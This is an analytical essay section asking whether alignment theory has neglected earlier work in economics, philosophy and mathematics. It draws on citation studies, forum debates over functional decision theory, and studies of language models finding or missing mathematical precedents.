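| Newer and older concept | Same idea? | Independent? | What the later work added | Cost of not knowing |
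|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and program equilibrium | Same setting, different program | Yes for the identity check, though superrationality may be a common source | Cooperation between programs with different code | Some duplicated work before publication |
| Cartesian frames and Chu spaces | Yes, including the maps | Unclear; Garrabrant announced the match himself | An interpretation in terms of agents and subagents | None visible |
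| Logical induction and theories of betting and forecasting | Partly; the method is similar but the problem is new | No for Dutch books and betting markets, unclear for the closer precedents | Prices for unproved sentences, and trust in one's own future beliefs | Perhaps a proof step they could have borrowed |
| Natural latents and common information | Equivalent in the exact case | Probably, but nobody has confirmed it | A guarantee of translation between two people's concepts | A delay in learning how small the errors can be |

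## Has alignment theory neglected existing scholarship?

Some of the researchers in these cases credited their predecessors and others didn't, but a few hand-picked cases can't show how common neglect is. The evidence on the field as a whole consists of many complaints and very few counts of how often neglect occurs.

### The complaints and what they rest on

In 2024 a researcher at Ericsson compared four areas of alignment research with academic work on AI, and concluded that alignment preprints often fail to mention highly relevant peer-reviewed articles. One example was AI safety via debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Computer scientists had already studied formal argument games for about two decades. In these games, exact rules determine what each side may assert, how it may reply and who wins. The original proposal doesn't mention these games,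 and other researchers later used the same kind of game to formalize it.

Anyone can check an omission like that, but the survey skipped agent foundations as too broad and vague to cover. It also praised a paper on cooperative AI for its thorough review of earlier work. One reader objected that a paper on human psychology doesn't need a paragraph about mice. The survey's author answered that a quick keyword search for closely related work would be enough. That is a modest demand, but keyword searches failed the forum members who looked for program equilibrium.

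A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, invited people to list concepts that the community had reinvented. One entry traced the newer decision theories to resolute choice and to Spohn's version of causal decision theory (CDT). Another concerned "conservation of expected evidence", the principle that a person can't expect new evidence to shift her belief in a particular direction. The grape grower, for instance, gives a dry week a probability of 0.7. She will hear "dry" with probability 0.62 and then believe in a dry week to about 0.90, or hear "rain" with probability 0.38 and drop to about 0.37. The average is

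0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.70,

which is where she started. Statisticians know this as a case of the law of iterated expectations. The person who listed it complained that the forum post that popularized the principle never mentions the law. Another participant doubted that anyone had rediscovered the theorem, and thought it had simply acquired a new name. A third entry, the "moral circle", turned out to be a standard term that the philosopher Peter Singer had introduced in 1981. The thread therefore mixes rediscovery with renaming and ordinary borrowing. Its length says little about how often reinvention happens, since people came there to list examples.

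In 2023, Nate Soares raised a different problem, which was that alignment researchers don't "stack". He wrote that four times as many good ones wouldn't finish the job in a quarter of the time, because each newcomer with a strong vision pursues a new direction. He saw no overlap between Kosoy's programme and Yudkowsky's or Wentworth's, though Appel had been able to speed up Kosoy's. Soares considered this pattern healthy in a young field but worrying if time was short. He was writing about colleagues rather than older scholarship, but researchers who seldom build on their colleagues' work also seem unlikely to build much on that of economists they have never met.

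Philosophers complain more about a lack of clarity than about missing citations. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, said in an interview that nobody had written up functional decision theory (FDT) and its relatives as rigorously as the causal and evidential theories. She couldn't tell whether FDT and its relatives were a real competitor to those theories or some intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

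The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that FDT gives almost no recommendations. If Newcomb's predictor runs a program similar but not identical to the agent's, FDT needs a way to determine what that program would have returned if the agent's had returned something else. One could estimate this statistically, by asking what the agent would expect of the predictor if she learned that her own function returns "one box". But suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among people who take both boxes. The statistical method then recommends taking one box, because doing so suggests that the agent lacks the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to avoid that kind of reasoning.

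The blogger addresses neglect only at the end of the essay, where he says that philosophers already knew of similar ideas and mostly rejected them. He first said that one academic decision theorist, Levinstein, accepts FDT, but corrected the number to zero, even though Levinstein had co-written a paper presenting the theory. He adds that when experts write papers explaining why a view is wrong, they are usually right. This overstates how much experts have written against FDT, since the two critiques he recommends are a forum post by MacAskill and a blog post by Schwarz.

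The most convincing testimony that the FDT paper neglected earlier scholarship comes from FDT's defenders, who had good reason to deny it. Someone then working at MIRI guessed that Schwarz's complaints about the missing comparison with Fisher and Gauthier were "completely legitimate". Another defender attributed the omission to AI researchers knowing the philosophical literature less well, and said that MIRI had too many other priorities for a proper scholarly dialogue. This leaves little to dispute about the FDT paper, but finding out whether the rest of the field has also neglected earlier work would require measurement.

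### Citation counts

Kirchner and colleagues nearly had the right data in 2022. They collected 707 alignment preprints and another 1,679 preprints that these cite, but used the cited preprints only to train a program to tell alignment research from other work. Their list of cited works included only preprints, so it could not contain Gauthier's book. They also didn't trace what forum posts cite.

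*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is more recent, but it studies the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. It analyzes co-authorship among 4,564 authors with more than one paper, rather than citations, on the grounds that citations are a noisy sign of intellectual engagement. Nobody seems to have published a citation analysis of agent foundations.

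The evidence is better for other parts of AI. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 77,000 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models, and 3.1 million citations from them. Less than 8% of the citations went to linguistics, and less than 3% to mathematics and psychology. The paper's index of how widely a field spreads its citations across other fields fell from 0.58 for NLP in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record, while most other fields showed no such decline. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that AI papers funded by large technology companies are more insular and favour recent work more strongly.

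AI researchers also cite newer work than they used to. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) called this tendency in NLP "citational amnesia" and showed that many of the most cited papers of the previous decade draw on a narrow range of years. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields and found that the average age of cited works in AI papers fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute the fall to how quickly these fields produce new work, not to researchers becoming more forgetful.

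Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a literature grows at a steady annual rate *g* and authors cite earlier papers at random. The average age of their references is then 1/ln(1 + *g*), which is about 13 years at 8% growth and about 7 years at 15%. A field whose growth rose from 8% to 15% would eventually see the average age of its references nearly halve, even if no one's reading habits changed.

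The same formula shows why the age of references would be a poor test of neglect in alignment research. According to Kirchner and colleagues, the field's output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, partly because the Alignment Forum opened in 2018. At that growth rate, references chosen at random from within the field would be less than two years old on average.

Alignment theory is therefore not the only insular field, but the comparison with language research may make agent foundations look better than it should. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) points out that Nguyen and Eger found no trend towards citing more recent work in mathematics or physics, and agent foundations is more like mathematics than like language model engineering. A paper on last year's best translation system may be obsolete, but Wyner's theorem is as true and useful now as it was in 1975, so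 a theorist has less excuse for missing it.

### Why researchers miss older work

Anyone can post an idea on a forum without first persuading a referee that it is new. A commenter on Soares's post argued that academics have to build on existing work to get published, whereas forum members have fun and earn karma (the site's points for popular posts) by reinventing things in their own formalism. But peer review is a weaker safeguard than the commenter suggested. Most NLP papers have to pass it, and the field has still become more insular. Those referees mostly work in NLP themselves, and a referee can notice a missing citation only if she knows the missing work. Schwarz could ask for references to Gauthier and Fisher because a philosophy journal had sent the FDT paper to him, a decision theorist.

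Different vocabularies make earlier work harder to find. A reader who knows infra-Bayesianism might search for "credal sets" and miss economists' work on a "non-unique prior". New terms can also lead researchers to forget where they learned an idea and sincerely report having reached it independently. In the thread on reinvented ideas, one participant said the community's jargon is so catchy that it was often hard to remember the original term, even for ideas first met in other sources.

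Some researchers also skip older work because they think it answers a different question. A participant in the discussion about MIRI, who leans towards causal decision theory, said that philosophers usually ask what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers ask what decision procedure to build into a machine. Someone can think it is rational to take both of Newcomb's boxes and still prefer to build a machine that takes one, because that machine would end up richer. On this view, a designer can safely ignore most of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

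But this doesn't excuse the FDT paper, which presents its theory as a rival to the philosophers' theories as well as a design for machines. It is also a poor reason to skip Gauthier, because he asks which disposition is best to have, and a designer faces nearly the same question.

### What the omissions cost

The easiest harm to trace is the time people spent repeating arguments that others had already had. A forum post set out Parfit's objections to Gauthier seven years before the FDT paper came out, but the paper contains no reply to them. MacAskill raised Parfit's distinction again in 2019, and he and Demski got little further with it. If the paper had addressed Parfit's examples, the discussion could have moved straight to what is new in FDT.

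Proving old results again has probably wasted much less effort, since the update rule in infra-Bayesianism and the program that cooperates only with copies of itself are both easy to work out. Wentworth and Lorell may have lost more by not starting from Wyner's work, though someone else has since supplied part of the missing calculation.

Failing to credit earlier work does more harm as time passes. A reader who follows the references in the paper by Aryal and colleagues won't find Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 update rule, or whatever economists have written about it since.

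The most serious harm may be that outsiders lose interest. If a philosopher like Greaves can't tell whether there is a theory to evaluate, she is unlikely to spend a year evaluating it. Agent foundations can't easily do without people who would check its arguments for free. Nobody knows how many have lost interest for this reason, and some would have done so anyway because they reject the conclusions.

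### The case for working things out again

Deriving a result is a good way to understand it, and people who start from their own problem sometimes notice things that specialists missed. The older theories would have helped Kosoy, who asked about learning, and Wentworth and Lorell, who asked about translation, but their questions went beyond what those theories covered.

Searching also takes time and often fails. Suppose a search takes one day and finding a precedent would save about 20 working days. The search is worth making if it has more than a 5% chance of success. The chance of finding a well-known result under a familiar name is easily above that. The chance is much lower for a result in an unfamiliar field under an unknown name, and the searcher can't tell in advance which kind she is looking for.

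A stronger version of the defence is that research aimed at other goals contributes little to alignment, however good it is. In one forum discussion of how much academia contributes, a participant guessed that the community's own researchers did about 70% of the valuable work on safety. Another wondered how much less useful research becomes when its author isn't thinking about dangerous AI, and would not have been surprised by any answer from 10% to 98%. That range is too wide for the argument to support much. The cases in the earlier sections give this defence mixed support. Todorov's penalty, which he designed for speed, offers weaker protection than Taylor's quantilizer, but analysts of financial risk who weren't thinking about AI already had the mathematics behind her optimality theorem.

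Academics also overlook earlier work. Economists and computer scientists seem to have reinvented program equilibrium about three times, and Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at quantilization two years after Taylor published it. Alignment researchers are therefore less unusual, but their omissions still do just as much harm.

The defence best supports deriving a result first and searching the literature afterwards, but it doesn't justify publishing without a search. The FairBot paper benefited from both the derivation and the search. Its authors lost nothing by crediting their predecessors, and readers could see at once that cooperation by proof was new.

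### Language models and independence

Language models have made precedents much easier to find. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for work on the problems of Paul Erdős. A website lists 1,105 of these problems and classed 685 as open at the end of October 2025, which roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. With GPT-5, Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten problems that nobody had marked as solved, and notable partial results on ten more.

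AI models still miss older work that goes by another name. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with no published solutions and had about 30 expert mathematicians referee the answers. On one problem, a system reduced part of the question to a rule about colourings. After a trivial change of scale, the rule is an instance of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture, which combinatorialists have studied for decades. The system did not make this connection, so it missed a published theorem that would have settled part of the problem.

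The referees found missing or faulty references in more than half of the 39 solutions. The worst cases involved a problem similar to one the mathematician Richard Schwartz had already solved in a published paper. One system followed parts of his paper line by line, even using the same letters as labels, but never cited it. Another used the same labels and cited two other papers on the subject but not his. Because the choice of labels is arbitrary, these matches point to copying.

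Copying is harder to spot when a model rephrases an idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that each of 50 AI-written research documents had an unacknowledged source, and to look for it. The experts judged that 18 of the documents either matched an existing method step by step or took a significant part of their method from two or three earlier papers. The original authors confirmed this for 12 documents, or 24% of the total. In a previous study by other researchers, experts who weren't looking for sources had rated such proposals as more novel than human ones. A built-in plagiarism check, which searched a database of papers and had a language model compare the results, rejected only about 1% of proposals.

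All 50 documents came from language models, so the study can't show whether suspicious experts would find as much in human work. The same method would suit agent foundations well. Specialists in economics, control or information theory could look for uncited precedents in a random sample of the field's papers, and in a sample from ordinary journals for comparison. This comparison would be the most direct way to measure neglect, and nobody seems to have tried it.

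*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) goes further, arguing that misattribution is built into how language models generate text, whatever their users intend. This claim is partly an expectation, because researchers have shown that models reproduce passages from their training data, and the paper infers that they do the same with ideas. The referees' reports in *First Proof Second Batch* are consistent with that inference, but they also describe one proof as correct and novel, with a different approach from the human solution.

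The Erdős problems give a rough idea of how often an apparently new result has a precedent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied a public record of AI contributions through June 2026. It counted about 60 results that AI systems had produced with little human help and for which nobody had found comparable literature, and about 25 more for which somebody found comparable literature afterwards. So roughly three in ten of the results that had looked new turned out to have a precedent. One of them, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), had appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

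The true share could be higher, because a search can't prove that no precedent exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges this limit for the first Erdős problem credited to an AI system working alone. A forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none, which is about as much assurance as anyone can get.

When a model trained on the literature produces an idea that is already in the literature, the match is almost worthless as evidence that the idea is natural. Suppose that the chance of transmission is 95%. With the invented figures used earlier for the other chances, the Bayes factor is

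(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 1.02.

The same problem affects a person who develops an idea in conversation with such a model. She may never have read *Morals by Agreement*, but the model's training data probably included discussions of it, and no one can tell from her memory or her bibliography whether a suggestion came from there. Quantilizers, FDT and infra-Bayesianism all date from 2020 or earlier, before researchers had such assistants, so whether they were independent still depends on what people had read and whom they had talked to.

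If a researcher defines a newer concept herself and keeps a dated draft before asking a language model for precedents, she can search older work with little effort and still treat a match as evidence that the concept is natural. If she asks the model to help with the definition, she may get a better one, but a later match with older work will be only weak evidence that the concept is natural.
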